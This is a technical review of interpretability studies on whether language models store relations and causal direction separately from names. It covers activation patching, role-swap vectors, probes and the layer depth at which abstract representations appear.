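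Copying the entire state is a useful check, because it would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged. So if editing part of a state has a larger effect than copying all of it, the edit probably works through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found such effects in unmodified models on natural tasks, for vectors trained to change the output. Researchers still disagree about how common the problem is, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). Makelov and colleagues argue that it is less likely in the residual stream, where Ding and Zhang made their edits, than inside a feed-forward layer.

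Edits can also produce hidden states that never occur when the model processes real text, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows with worked examples. This is more likely when the added vector is five times its natural size, as in the graph experiment. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore includes a test in which the added vector is only as long as the difference between the hidden states for two prompts.

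Even a successful edit at natural size doesn't identify the one vector that the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if J is the matrix that turns small changes in a state into changes in the output, any vector u with J u = 0 can be added to a steering vector v without a visible effect, since J(v + u) = J v. For traits such as politeness, they calculated steering vectors by two different methods in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on the text differed little. (Two vectors that both had hardly any effect would also look alike in this comparison.)

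To show that a model uses the supposed direction signal, an edit that copies only that signal from one story to another would have to work at the signal's natural size and with several wordings, and have no larger effect than copying the entire state. The answers should also be names, so that a copied "yes" or "no" can't produce the result. Experiments that swap names and roles inside a model come closer to meeting these conditions.

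## Swapping names and roles inside the model

The strongest evidence that language models store a relation separately from the names in it comes from editing their hidden states at the name tokens in a story. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two relationships among three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol". They then asked about a relationship that follows from these two, such as whether Alice is Carol's grandmother.

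The experiments used 14 settings of four kinds: family trees, orderings (by age, height or compass direction, for example), equivalences and signed interactions. The two signed-interaction settings come closest to causation. In one, genes activate or repress one another, so if gene axs activates bpy and bpy represses chh, then axs represses chh. In the other, neurons excite or inhibit one another.

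Models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably in most settings. They did just as well when random three-letter strings replaced the ordinary names. But every name was a single token, so the experiments don't cover invented words that a model splits into several tokens.

### Putting Eve in Beth's place

Qin and colleagues recorded the hidden state of every token at every layer for the story about Alice, Beth and Carol, and for a second story with the same structure, "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona". They then built what they call a mosaic from the first story's states, replacing those at the first mention of Beth with those from the first mention of Eve. They asked questions while holding the story's states at these values, so the mosaic was the model's only source of information about the family.

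The model's answers about Eve should depend on how it stores a story. Qin and colleagues considered four possibilities:

| How the model might store the story | Eve's mother | Eve's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute tagging: each daughter's token carries a fact such as "has mother Alice" | Daisy | none given |
| Position code: the model keeps only which word came where | Alice | none given |
| Each sentence has its own mother role and daughter role | Alice | none given |
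| The whole story has one structure with three roles, and each role has a name | Alice | Carol |

Attribute tagging seemed plausible because models appear to store facts from their training this way. Under attribute tagging, Eve's states would bring the fact "has mother Daisy" with them. Under a position code, the mosaic would mean "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which leaves Eve without a daughter.

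Google's Gemma-3-27B treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, and Carol as Alice's granddaughter. The researchers ran 50 trials with new names each time. Eve's link to Alice rules out attribute tagging. Her link to Carol is more surprising, because the sentence about Carol still began with "Beth". The model could connect Eve to Carol only if Eve's states shared something other than the name with the second mention of Beth. When asked who Alice's daughter was, the model divided its probability between Beth and Eve, which makes sense if both names now had the same role.

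Two further controls are evidence against a position code. In the first, the researchers swapped the states of Alice and Beth within a story, so that each received the position signal the transformer normally gives the other. In the second, they took Alice's states from a prompt with extra spaces at the start, which moved her to the token number Beth had in the original prompt, and did the reverse for Beth. The answers hardly changed in either case.

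These edits avoid several problems with Ding and Zhang's. The inserted states came from a real story at their natural size, and some of the answers were names, so a copied "yes" can't explain the result. But because the edits replaced Beth's states with Eve's at every layer at once, they don't show at which layer the model separates roles from names.

### Adding a name and a role

Qin and colleagues also tested a simple formula for the states at a name's token:

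a(n, s) ≈ name(n) + role(s)

Here n is the name, s is its role in the story, and a(n, s) is the token's state. If the formula holds, moving any person from one role to another changes the state by the same vector. Researchers can estimate this role-swap vector by placing Daisy in each role in turn and subtracting one state from the other, which cancels the part that depends on her name.

In an invented example, each state has two numbers:

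| Person and role | Name part | Role part | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy as grandmother | (2, 5) | (1, 2) | (3, 7) |
| Daisy as granddaughter | (2, 5) | (3, −1) | (5, 4) |
| Alice as grandmother | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (5, 3) |
| Carol as granddaughter | (1, 3) | (3, −1) | (4, 2) |

The role-swap vector is (5, 4) − (3, 7) = (2, −3). Computing and applying it doesn't require knowing the separate name and role parts. Adding it to Alice's state gives (7, 0), her name part plus the granddaughter part. Subtracting it from Carol's state gives (2, 5), her name part plus the grandmother part.

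When the researchers did this with real states, the models mostly behaved as if the two people had traded roles, even though the vector came from stories with entirely different names. (Shu's shared vector for matching colours also carried over to new names, but its effects on the answers were tiny.) The main exceptions were three spatial settings, such as places north and south of each other. Qin and colleagues suspect this is because the tokens after a name hold a copy of its role, which the edit left in place. The two equivalence settings can't test the swap, because "x equals z" means the same after it.

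The formula helps with the question of what "factored out" means. The name is still in the state, so the strict sense fails at these tokens, but the role takes the same form for every name, which is the loose sense. The formula also predicts when a linear probe will transfer. For a probe with weights w,

w·a(n, s) ≈ w·name(n) + w·role(s)

The first term shifts the score by an amount that depends on the name, while the second is the same for every name. If unfamiliar names all shift the score in the same direction, every score can end up on one side of the threshold. This may have happened to Ding and Zhang's probe in the middle layers, though they applied it to the last token of the question, not to the name tokens.

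### From names to roles and back

The experiment relevant to layer depth relies on how attention works. At each layer, a model computes a key and a value from the hidden state of every story token. When it processes a later token, it computes a query from that token's state and compares this query with all the keys to determine which story tokens to attend to. It then takes in information mostly from the values of the tokens whose keys match.

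To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model that stores names and roles separately would have to take three steps:

1. A query containing the name Beth matches a key with that name, and the value supplies Beth's role.
2. The model follows the link between roles from daughter to mother.
3. A query containing the mother's role matches a key with that role, and the value supplies the name Alice.

The first step needs names in the keys, and the third needs them in the values. To check the order of these steps, Qin and colleagues replaced some keys and values with their averages over 100 prompts that had different names but the same relationships, which blurs the names and preserves the roles. The models still answered correctly when information about names survived only in the keys of the first half of the layers and the values of the second half. They did not when it survived only in the early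 values and the late keys.

Processing therefore runs from name to role, then among roles, then back to a name. If the answer is a name, the model has to bring that name back in the later layers, after the most abstract stage, so representations don't become steadily more abstract toward the output.

For yes-or-no questions, the model can compare roles without retrieving any name. When the researchers blurred the names in all the values and in the keys of the second half, Gemma-3-27B lost little accuracy on these questions. So after the midpoint, nothing the model took from the story depended on the names. This is the best support so far for the hypothesis about later layers, since Ding and Zhang also asked yes-or-no questions. But a late state could still be independent of names just because it contains a "yes".

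Splitting the Qwen models halfway through the network did not preserve performance, so Qin and colleagues moved the split to two thirds of the way through. They infer that these models may still be looking up names after the midpoint. Ding and Zhang used a Qwen model with 28 layers, where a split at two thirds would fall at layer 18. Their probe transferred badly at layer 16 and well at layer 20. The match is suggestive, but Ding and Zhang used an older generation of Qwen and different questions, and Qin and colleagues report only these two splits.

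The researchers also looked for the smallest set of keys and values that could carry the names. In Gemma-3-27B, about 1% of the keys and values, spread over many layers, were enough for the family stories. At some stages of the search, the remaining 99% could also support the answers on their own, so the model has other ways to retrieve the names.

Qin and colleagues edited some of these values, replacing those that supply Alice's name with those for Daisy. The model then contradicted itself, answering that Beth's mother was Daisy but that Alice's daughter was still Beth. The two questions depend on different entries, one that leads from a role to the name Alice and one that leads from the name Alice to a role. If the same is true of causes, an edit could change the answer to one of the questions "What caused the flood?" and "What did the storm cause?" but not the other, so a test that asks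 only one of them would be incomplete.

### Links between neighbours

In the middle step, the model could either store each stated link and combine the links when a question arrives, or work out everyone's place in the family while reading. To find out which, Qin and colleagues took the story in which Carol is Alice's granddaughter and replaced the states for its last words, "has daughter Carol", with states from "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", where Carol is Alice's sister.

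The models mostly still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter, so those states recorded her link to Beth and not her place relative to Alice. But when the researchers exchanged the two stories, Gemma-3-27B followed the inserted states on some questions and the original story on others. Llama-3.1-70B also deviated on one question in the original experiment.

If causal stories work the same way, a model that has read that Trune causes Vork and Vork causes Lumbo has no finished record that Trune causes Lumbo until a question requires one. This would also help explain why Denning and colleagues found so little information about roles at a sentence's full stop, where no question had been asked.

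### Signed interactions and smaller models

In Gemma-3-27B, results differed between the two signed settings, neurons and genes, even though both use the same kind of reasoning and invented names. For neurons, the supplement lists no failures, and 0.73% of the keys and values were enough to carry the names. For genes, one question after the Eve-for-Beth swap and two after the role swap gave unexpected results, and the model needed 11.42% of the keys and values. Qin and colleagues attribute such results to poor performance on the task itself. The edits are judged by the model's own answers, so they reveal little when those answers are unreliable to begin with.

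The neuron setting is therefore the closest thing to a demonstration for causal relations, because it combines invented names, one thing acting on another, and edits that worked. But the relation that varied was whether a neuron excites or inhibits the next one, and the acting neuron always came first in the sentence.

Llama-3.1-8B gave unexpected results after the swap in the family stories, and again performed poorly on the task. It also needed 14.06% of its keys and values, compared with 0.88% in Llama-3.1-70B. Ding and Zhang ran their transfer test on a 7-billion-parameter model, smaller than those Qin and colleagues found to answer reliably. But Ding and Zhang's questions about a single causal link were easier, so a smaller model might answer them using the same mechanism.

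### Other accounts of binding

Three other groups of experiments also find name-independent codes, and they locate them mostly in the early and middle layers.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-70B on patterns of arbitrary words. The model sees two examples of a pattern and then has to complete "hat car". After examples such as "dog cup dog" and "sun pen sun", the correct answer is "hat". After examples like "cup dog dog", it is "car". The model was right 95% of the time.

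They identified attention heads by copying their outputs between prompts. "Dog cup dog" and "cup dog dog" both end in "dog", but in the first the last word repeats the first word, and in the second it repeats the middle one. Copying a head's output at that token should therefore change the completion only if the output carries the word's role in the pattern. This picked out three groups of heads:

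- In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" turn each word into a code for its role.
- In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" predict which role comes next.
- In late layers, "retrieval heads" look up the word that fills that role.

Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while removing other heads from the same layers had little effect until almost all of them were gone.

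This is the same sequence as in the experiments with Alice and Beth, though the two findings are somewhat less than independent because Jonathan Cohen worked on both studies. Yang and colleagues also found that the outputs of the first two groups still contained some information about the words, so the codes were not perfectly abstract. The task only requires judging whether two words are the same, a relation that has no direction.

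*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) uses longer texts with several facts about each person. For example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. The paper reports that in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the state at a word like "Berlin" contains one number for the person and one for the relation. In this example, Jose is the second person and "lives in" is the second relation. Plotted against each other, these numbers form a grid with one cell for each combination of person and relation.

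The signal was strongest in layers 10 to 20 and peaked around layer 15, about halfway through Llama3's 32 layers. To test whether the model uses the grid, the researchers moved the state for "Berlin" around in it and asked for Jose's city. The score for "Berlin" was highest when the state was in its own cell and fell as it moved away. Moving states along random vectors made almost no difference.

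A grid probe fitted on one subject, such as cities, worked less well on others. It worked much better after they shifted the states by the average difference between the two subjects. This resembles the shifted threshold that may have affected Ding and Zhang's probe. However, the correction uses a separate shift for each cell, so whoever applies it must already know which cell a word belongs to. Such a correction should improve the reading almost automatically. A single shift for all cells would be a fairer test.

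*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, an earlier paper by Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, found a simpler code. Its texts list the contents of boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In Llama2-7B, the states for the boxes lie along a line in the order the text mentions them, most clearly in middle layers such as layer 8 of 32. Moving the state for Box Z one step along the line made the model answer that Box Z contains the stone, and moving it two steps changed the answer to the map. Some later steps were less exact. Adding filler words before the list did not change the code, so it reflects the order of the entities, not token positions.

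This code is independent of names, since it works for any box. But it represents order of mention, so a model that applied it to "Trune causes Vork" would reliably mark Trune as the first name mentioned, without encoding anything about causes.

### Word order or sentence structure

The additive formula has a limit that matters for the last token of a question. It works because each name has its own token. If a model added two names and two roles into a single state, it would lose track of which belongs to which:

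name(Alice) + role(mother) + name(Beth) + role(daughter) = name(Beth) + role(mother) + name(Alice) + role(daughter)

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a formula without this problem. It multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector, then adds up the results for all the words. They fitted the formula to the states at full stops in seven models, using several candidate sets of roles. They then checked whether a separate decoder could rebuild the sentence from the formula's output.

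The decoder rebuilt every simple sentence, such as "The captain helped the baker". So the state at the full stop does distinguish that sentence from "The baker helped the captain", though Denning and colleagues' results might have suggested otherwise. For sentences with more varied grammar, including passives, roles based on a word's distance from each end of the sentence worked much better than roles based on grammar. The state seems to record mainly word order. That would give little help to a classifier that has to recognise the giver in an unfamiliar sentence structure, which would explain Denning and colleagues' low scores.

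McCoy and colleagues got different results when they gave a model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20b, the task of rewriting sentences in the passive or the present tense. They edited the model's states for all the words in a sentence, for instance to move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists". In the present-tense task, 98% of the edits that moved adjectives made the model output the present-tense version of the altered sentence. In a separate comparison, edits based on sentence structure worked well, but edits based only on word order mostly failed.

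They also found that editing a word's own token was usually enough to replace the word, but not to change its role. Information about structure is spread over several tokens, which supports the explanation Qin and colleagues gave for their exceptions in the spatial settings.

The edited sentences varied in their adjectives and subordinate clauses, but their basic form was always subject, verb, object. The agent therefore came before the person acted on, so the experiment can't distinguish being the agent from being the first noun.

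### Stories that name the effect first

None of these studies tests causal statements that mention the effect before the cause. This matters because models from 2024 often treated the event mentioned first as the cause.

Qin and colleagues' controls for position do not rule out a code for order of mention. When they moved Alice to Beth's token number, Alice was still the first person in her story. When they exchanged the two women's states, any code for "first person mentioned" would have moved with them. Their stories for the role swap also always had the same wording as the stories that supplied the vector. In the family stories with "has daughter", the grandmother is always mentioned first, so the role-swap vector could stand for "granddaughter instead of grandmother" or for "third instead of first".

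If the role stands for order of mention, the model could still represent causal direction independently of names. The roles would only label the entities as first and second, and the direction would be in the link between them, as in "the first thing causes the second". But the model would have no general marker for causes, so a probe trained on these labels would fail on stories that name the effect first.

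Two wordings of the same causal chain would distinguish these possibilities:

- "Trune causes Vork. Vork causes Lumbo."
- "Lumbo results from Vork. Vork results from Trune."

Researchers could estimate the role-swap vector from stories with the first wording, by subtracting the state of the first thing mentioned from the state of the last, and then apply it to a story with the second wording. If the vector represents order of mention, adding it to Lumbo and subtracting it from Trune should make the model treat Lumbo as the original cause. If it represents causal role, subtracting it from Lumbo and adding it to Trune should have that effect instead.

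Qin and colleagues have published their code, and their family stories already come in both wordings, "has daughter" and "has mother", so they could run the family version of this test without writing new stories.

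## At what depth abstract information appears in general

The return of names in the late layers fits poorly with the "known result" Ding and Zhang appeal to, that deeper layers hold more abstract representations. The best available check on that result comes from the many studies that measure how hidden states change with depth but don't address causation.

### Where the idea comes from

In the usual description of a transformer, early layers handle grammar, middle layers start on meaning, and late layers combine information across the whole text. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, cites two 2019 studies of BERT for this description, "What does BERT learn about the structure of language?" and "BERT rediscovers the classical NLP pipeline". The classical pipeline is older language software that labelled parts of speech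 and parsed the grammar before it dealt with meaning. Bogdan suspects that the description also comes partly from other kinds of neural network, and notes that few people have tested it on modern language models.

Findings about BERT's last layers may not apply to modern language models. BERT learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas today's models predict the next word from the words before it. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin et al., 2025) compared five image models, and its results suggest that this difference matters. Four of the models had learned by labelling images, reconstructing hidden patches or matching altered copies of an image, and their states became steadily more useful for classifying images up to the final layers. The fifth, AIM, predicts the next patch of an image from the previous ones, and its middle layers were the most useful. The rule that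 deeper layers are more abstract may therefore hold for many networks but be unreliable for those that predict the next item in a sequence.

### Relation components in the late layers

The best evidence for late abstraction in a language model comes from *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, which studies Google's Gemma 2 2B. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of thousands (here 16,384 per layer). They linked features in neighbouring layers that switched on and off together across a prompt, with a correlation above 0.9, and dropped features that respond to more than 1% of all text. What remained fell into a few connected groups, or components, such as one for China and one for capital cities. (Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing tool also draws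 graphs of features across layers, but these can have hundreds of densely connected nodes, which someone then has to group by hand.)

Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, as did every component for an individual word. Most components for relations, such as "capital of" or "translate into French", occupied only the last quarter to half of the network. Switching off the China component and amplifying the Nigeria one made the model answer questions about China as if they concerned Nigeria. Across all the country questions, such swaps worked 96% of the time for countries, 93% for relations and 90% for both at once.

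The relation components are largely entity-independent, since nearly the same component appears whether the question is about China or Nigeria. But they seem to select a kind of output word. Switching off the capital-city component changed the model's top guesses for China's capital from "Beijing" at 97% to scattered words including "the" and "China". A component for naming a capital city would naturally sit near the output, and it does not represent which event caused which.

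The late pattern also had exceptions. Removing individual features from the components for translation languages and for capitalization had a stronger effect in earlier layers than in later ones. Components for changing verbs, for example into the past tense, spanned more of the network. Swapping in the relations "synonym of", "antonym of" and "past tense of" never worked, so the method may have missed how the model represents them. The late layers also still represent specific entities and words, as the components for China and for the word "love" spanned nearly the entire network.

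### A peak in the middle

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, took a more general approach. Each hidden state in their models has 4,096 numbers, but the states that real text produces vary in far fewer independent ways, on the order of ten. They estimated this number, the intrinsic dimension, from distances between states. If the states fill a d-dimensional space evenly, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r^d, so

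distance to neighbour number 2k / distance to neighbour number k ≈ 2^(1/d)

The ratio is 2 if the states lie along a line (d = 1) and only about 1.07 if d = 10.

They applied this to the last token of 20-token passages in five models, each with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters. In Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, the dimension rose at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20 (19 to 63% of the model's depth). In OPT, the peak ran from layer 17 to layer 23 (53 to 72%). Shuffling the words flattened the peak, and the peak appeared in Pythia only during training.

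As the dimension rose, probes became less accurate at recovering a passage's length or whether it contained a particular word. Probes for whether a sentence was grammatical, whether it made sense, and whether it described two events in a plausible order were at or near their best accuracy within the peak. The event-order task comes closest to causal direction, but a probe could succeed at it by using the model's knowledge of which events usually come first, so it doesn't test whether the model represents direction independently of the entities involved.

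After the peak, accuracy on meaning and grammar stayed mostly level, but particular words became easier to detect again. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the model needs concrete words as it prepares its output. The paper on lexicality found the same partial recovery of token identity. These models were therefore most abstract in the middle layers in the strict sense of "factored out". Abstraction in the loose sense, where a probe can read a property despite the names, did not increase much after those layers.

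Skean and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They used the states at every layer of Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba (which is not a transformer) as summaries of texts in 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average advantage was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model. These results provide little evidence about causal direction, however, because a good clustering of texts by topic would put "smoking causes cancer" and "cancer causes smoking" together.

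Their account of the middle layers appears to contradict Cheng and colleagues. Where Cheng and colleagues saw an expansion in the middle, Skean and colleagues saw compression. They measured

entropy = −Σ p log p

where the values of p are the shares of a prompt's total variation that lie along different axes. If every token's state pointed the same way, one share would be 1 and the entropy 0. In Pythia this number dipped sharply in the middle layers. But it compares tokens within one prompt, while Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of many prompts. A model whose tokens all absorb the same context will make them more alike within a prompt even as it makes different prompts easier to tell apart.

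### One set of concepts for several languages

Translation is a cleaner test of whether a model separates meaning from words, because languages use different words for the same meaning. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 lists of French words with their Chinese translations, ending just before the translation of "fleur". They then used a technique called the logit lens, which takes the hidden state after each layer and converts it into word probabilities using the model's final step.

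In the 70-billion-parameter version, which has 80 layers, the lens gave nearly uniform probabilities up to layer 40, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a possible 15. The English word "flower" dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 (51 to 88% depth), and the correct Chinese word took over only in the last ten layers. Wendler and colleagues propose that the model moves from an "input space" through a "concept space" to an "output space", and that its concepts lie closer to English words because almost 90% of its training text was English. The lens can't detect parts of a state that don't affect the probability of any output word, and by their measure these parts made up most of the state until about layer 70.

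Other work broadly agrees about the depth. *Sparse Feature Coactivation* cites experiments by Dumas and colleagues (2025), who used activation patching to change the concept and the output language independently. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes multilingual models in which representations in different languages became more correlated until about three quarters of the way through the model, then less correlated.

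Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, dispute that the shared space is neutral between languages. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked how often the English equivalent of a word showed up in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model trained on the most languages. Vectors calculated from English sentences also steered models toward a topic in another language better than vectors calculated from sentences in that language, though the two should work equally well if the space were neutral.

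A shared code can thus be general and still favour the most common way of saying something, so a representation of causal direction might work best for stories with ordinary wording such as "X causes Y". At layer 16 (57% depth), Ding and Zhang's probe for English stories transferred poorly to the Chinese versions. If Qwen resembles Llama 2, that layer falls within the concept phase, so either the shared code does not cover causal questions or their probe failed to detect it.

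### Relations in the middle, answers later

Bogdan compared information of different complexity in one model, Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. Properties of a single object, such as whether it is edible, were easiest to read at layers 2 to 7 (7 to 25% of the model's depth). Relations between two items, such as whether a church and an organ go together, were easiest to read at layers 8 to 12 (29 to 43%), and analogies at layers 10 to 15 (36 to 54%). After that, single-object properties and simple relations gradually became harder to read.

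Two of these tests bear on the hypothesis about causes. In one, classifiers were trained to predict whether herbivores would eat a given food and then tested on carnivores, or the reverse, so they could not rely on the animals seen in training. Because the foods' labels flip between the two groups, Bogdan first rescaled the states to remove each food's average. The classifiers did best at layer 10. The other test used analogies such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", and the classifier had to reject "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg". Valid analogies could also run backwards in both halves, so the answer depended on whether the two pairs ran in the same direction. The signal for this was strongest at around half depth. Ding and Zhang's probe needs a similar signal, a match between the direction in the story and the direction in the question.

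Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, went further by testing whether a model uses such a relation. They told Llama-3.1-8B that a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, which is the same length of time as from May 13 to a date the model has to supply. The answer, July, depends on the interval between the first two months. This relation has a direction, because swapping January and March would change "two months later" to "two months earlier" and the answer to March.

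They varied the three months A, B and C independently and split the last token's state into parts by averaging. The part that belongs jointly to A and B is

joint part for A and B = average state over all C − overall average − part for A alone − part for B alone

In the middle layers, this joint part depended mostly on the interval between the two months rather than on which months they were. Removing it reduced accuracy most at about layers 15 to 17 of 32. From layer 17 or 18, the model relied instead on a part that combined all three months and varied with the answer. Six other models, including Qwen-2.5-7B, showed the same pattern, and the interval representation transferred between types of sequence, such as from hours to months.

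So a directed relation did appear at the last token in a form that did not depend on the particular entities, and the model used it. But the relation appeared halfway through the layers, and the model then replaced it with the answer. Months also have a fixed order that the model learned in training, whereas a story has to supply its own causal links. The intervals between the other pairs of months were just as readable, yet removing them changed almost nothing. A control experiment suggested that mentioning two months together is enough to produce such a pattern.

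A probe trained on one subject area may not work on another, even in the middle layers, because a model can encode the areas along different axes. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) examined relations such as "Osaka is part of Japan" in four models. The intermediate layers encoded each subject area (places, people, organisms and so on) along largely separate axes, though the hierarchies had a similar shape in each.

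### Larger models

The clear order of items, relations and analogies did not hold in Bogdan's larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Information about relations and analogies peaked twice across its 80 layers, at layers 12 to 16 (15 to 20% of the way through the model) and again at layers 25 to 33 (31 to 41%). In the second half of the model, neighbouring attention layers alternated between carrying a lot of this information and carrying little.

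Bogdan tentatively suggests two explanations for the double peak. The model might run two hierarchies, one for phrases and one for the wider context, or it might revise its first reading of a phrase in light of the rest of the text. The two models differ in more than size, because the larger one was also trained as an assistant. Still, large models may have no single "depth of abstraction", and a finding about a 7-billion-parameter model could look quite different in one ten times the size.

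Better models may also process abstract information in earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues tested five models on three collections of text and found that the high-dimensional phase started earlier in models that predicted text more accurately (the rank correlation between starting layer and prediction error was 0.65).

### From reading the prompt to choosing a word

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that a transformer works in four stages. It first joins word pieces into words, then builds features of the text, then converts these into candidate next words, and finally refines the prediction. Their evidence comes from Pythia, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked for "prediction neurons", which raise the probability of particular words, and "suppression neurons", which lower it. Prediction neurons appeared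 about halfway through the layers, were most common at around 85% depth and then declined, while suppression neurons were most concentrated in the final layers.

They call the boundaries between stages fuzzy. Deleting a middle layer or swapping it with its neighbour left most predictions unchanged, so adjacent layers evidently do overlapping work. That is a reason not to read much into which layer a probe does best on.

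Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, tested a similar division by editing states in three models, including Qwen 2.5 7B. The prompts asked which month comes a given number of months after another. Changing the state at the starting month, for instance from January toward March, affected the answer mostly in the first two thirds of the layers. Changing the state at the last token from one predicted month toward another affected the answer mostly in the last third. In a 28-layer model, the switch would come at roughly layer 19.

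The logit lens shows a similar pattern for ordinary text. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) found that states in the early layers of Gemma-2-2B decode to the current word, and states in the late layers decode to the next word. The shift occurs around layer 17 of 26, or 65% of the way through the model. In between, the decoded words mostly had no clear connection to either.

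### Where the causal probe's peak falls

The table sets the peak in Ding and Zhang's transfer accuracy beside the other results:

| Source | What they located | Model | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | High-dimensional phase | Four 32-layer models | 19–63% |
| Bogdan | Best reading of two-item relations | Llama-3.2-3B | 29–43% |
| Bogdan | Best reading of analogies | Llama-3.2-3B | 36–54% |
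| Arora and colleagues | Use of the interval between months | Llama-3.1-8B | about half |
| Wendler and colleagues | Concept phase | Llama 2 70B | 51–88% |
| Haim and McNamee | Edits to the predicted answer work | Three models | last third |
| Lad and colleagues | Most prediction neurons | 11 models | about 85% |
| Ding and Zhang | Best causal transfer | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86% |

Transfer of causal direction peaked in the layers where models convert intermediate results into a next-word prediction. If abstraction grew steadily with depth, we would expect the best transfer at the last layer, and if it peaked in the middle, around layers 8 to 16. At layer 16, the probe was close to chance. The jump in transfer between layers 16 and 20 coincides with the switch that Haim and McNamee found in the same family of model.

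The choice of token is one of several things that could have moved the peak there, because information from a story may reach the last token late. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the text of interest and read the state at the end, every peak shifted to deeper layers, although the information was no more abstract. CounterBench's stories and CLadder's questions differ in length and layout, so the relevant information may reach the last token at different depths.

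The depth of the causal peak also depends on the measure. By accuracy on familiar stories, the peak would be one of the earliest in the table. It is late only when measured by transfer, and a shifted threshold may have hidden transfer at earlier layers. None of the studies of middle layers tested probes on such a large change of wording, so they don't rule out that relations become readable in the middle layers and only later take a form common to very different texts.

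The simplest explanation is that these layers are close to the output, so the probe may have detected the model's upcoming "yes" or "no". This is possible even though the model's answers were often wrong. A model can answer "yes" to both questions in a pair but give "yes" a higher probability for the forward one. It would then get half the questions right, while a probe sensitive to that difference could separate them. This explanation would also fit the drop at the last layer, since the final layers remove features that the next word doesn't need.

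The logit lens could test, with little compute, whether the probe is only detecting the answer as it forms. If the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" at layers 20 and 24 separates forward from reversed questions as well as the probe does, the probe is probably detecting the forming answer. If the difference does much worse, the late layers contain information about the story's causal direction beyond the coming answer.

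### Why abstraction might grow with depth

The simplest explanation is composition. A layer can only combine what earlier layers have already written, so a model can't relate two things before it has identified them. Arora and colleagues provide the most direct evidence: removing the joint representation of the first two months at layer 15 prevented the later representation of the answer from forming. Composition explains why abstraction rises in the first half of the network, but not why it keeps rising after the model has combined everything it needs.

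Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, also favour composition. Intermediate layers predict people's brain activity during language processing better than output layers do, and Cheng and Antonello found that how well a layer does this closely tracked its intrinsic dimension. They give initial evidence that composition, rather than next-word prediction, explains this link. As training continued, the first phase, in which the model composes meaning, took up fewer layers.

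Skean and colleagues instead attribute the middle peak to the training objective, mainly because only one of the five image models had such a peak, and it was the one that predicts the next patch. The five models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. BERT is evidence against this explanation, because it isn't trained to predict the next word, yet its intermediate layers also beat its last layer on the text tasks. However, BERT did show much less compression in its middle layers than Pythia.

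The training objective explains the late decline in abstract information better than the earlier rise. A model trained to predict the next word must end with a state that selects one, and there is little reason for that state to retain a general description of the text. Lys and colleagues reasoned that the residual stream still carries the current word when the model needs the next one, so they trained small GPT-2-style models that could learn at which layer to weaken the stream. The models learned to weaken it at the final layer, and accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The gain suggests that leftover information about the current word somewhat hurts prediction near the output. But the experiment measured only prediction, so it is unknown whether the change made any layer more abstract.
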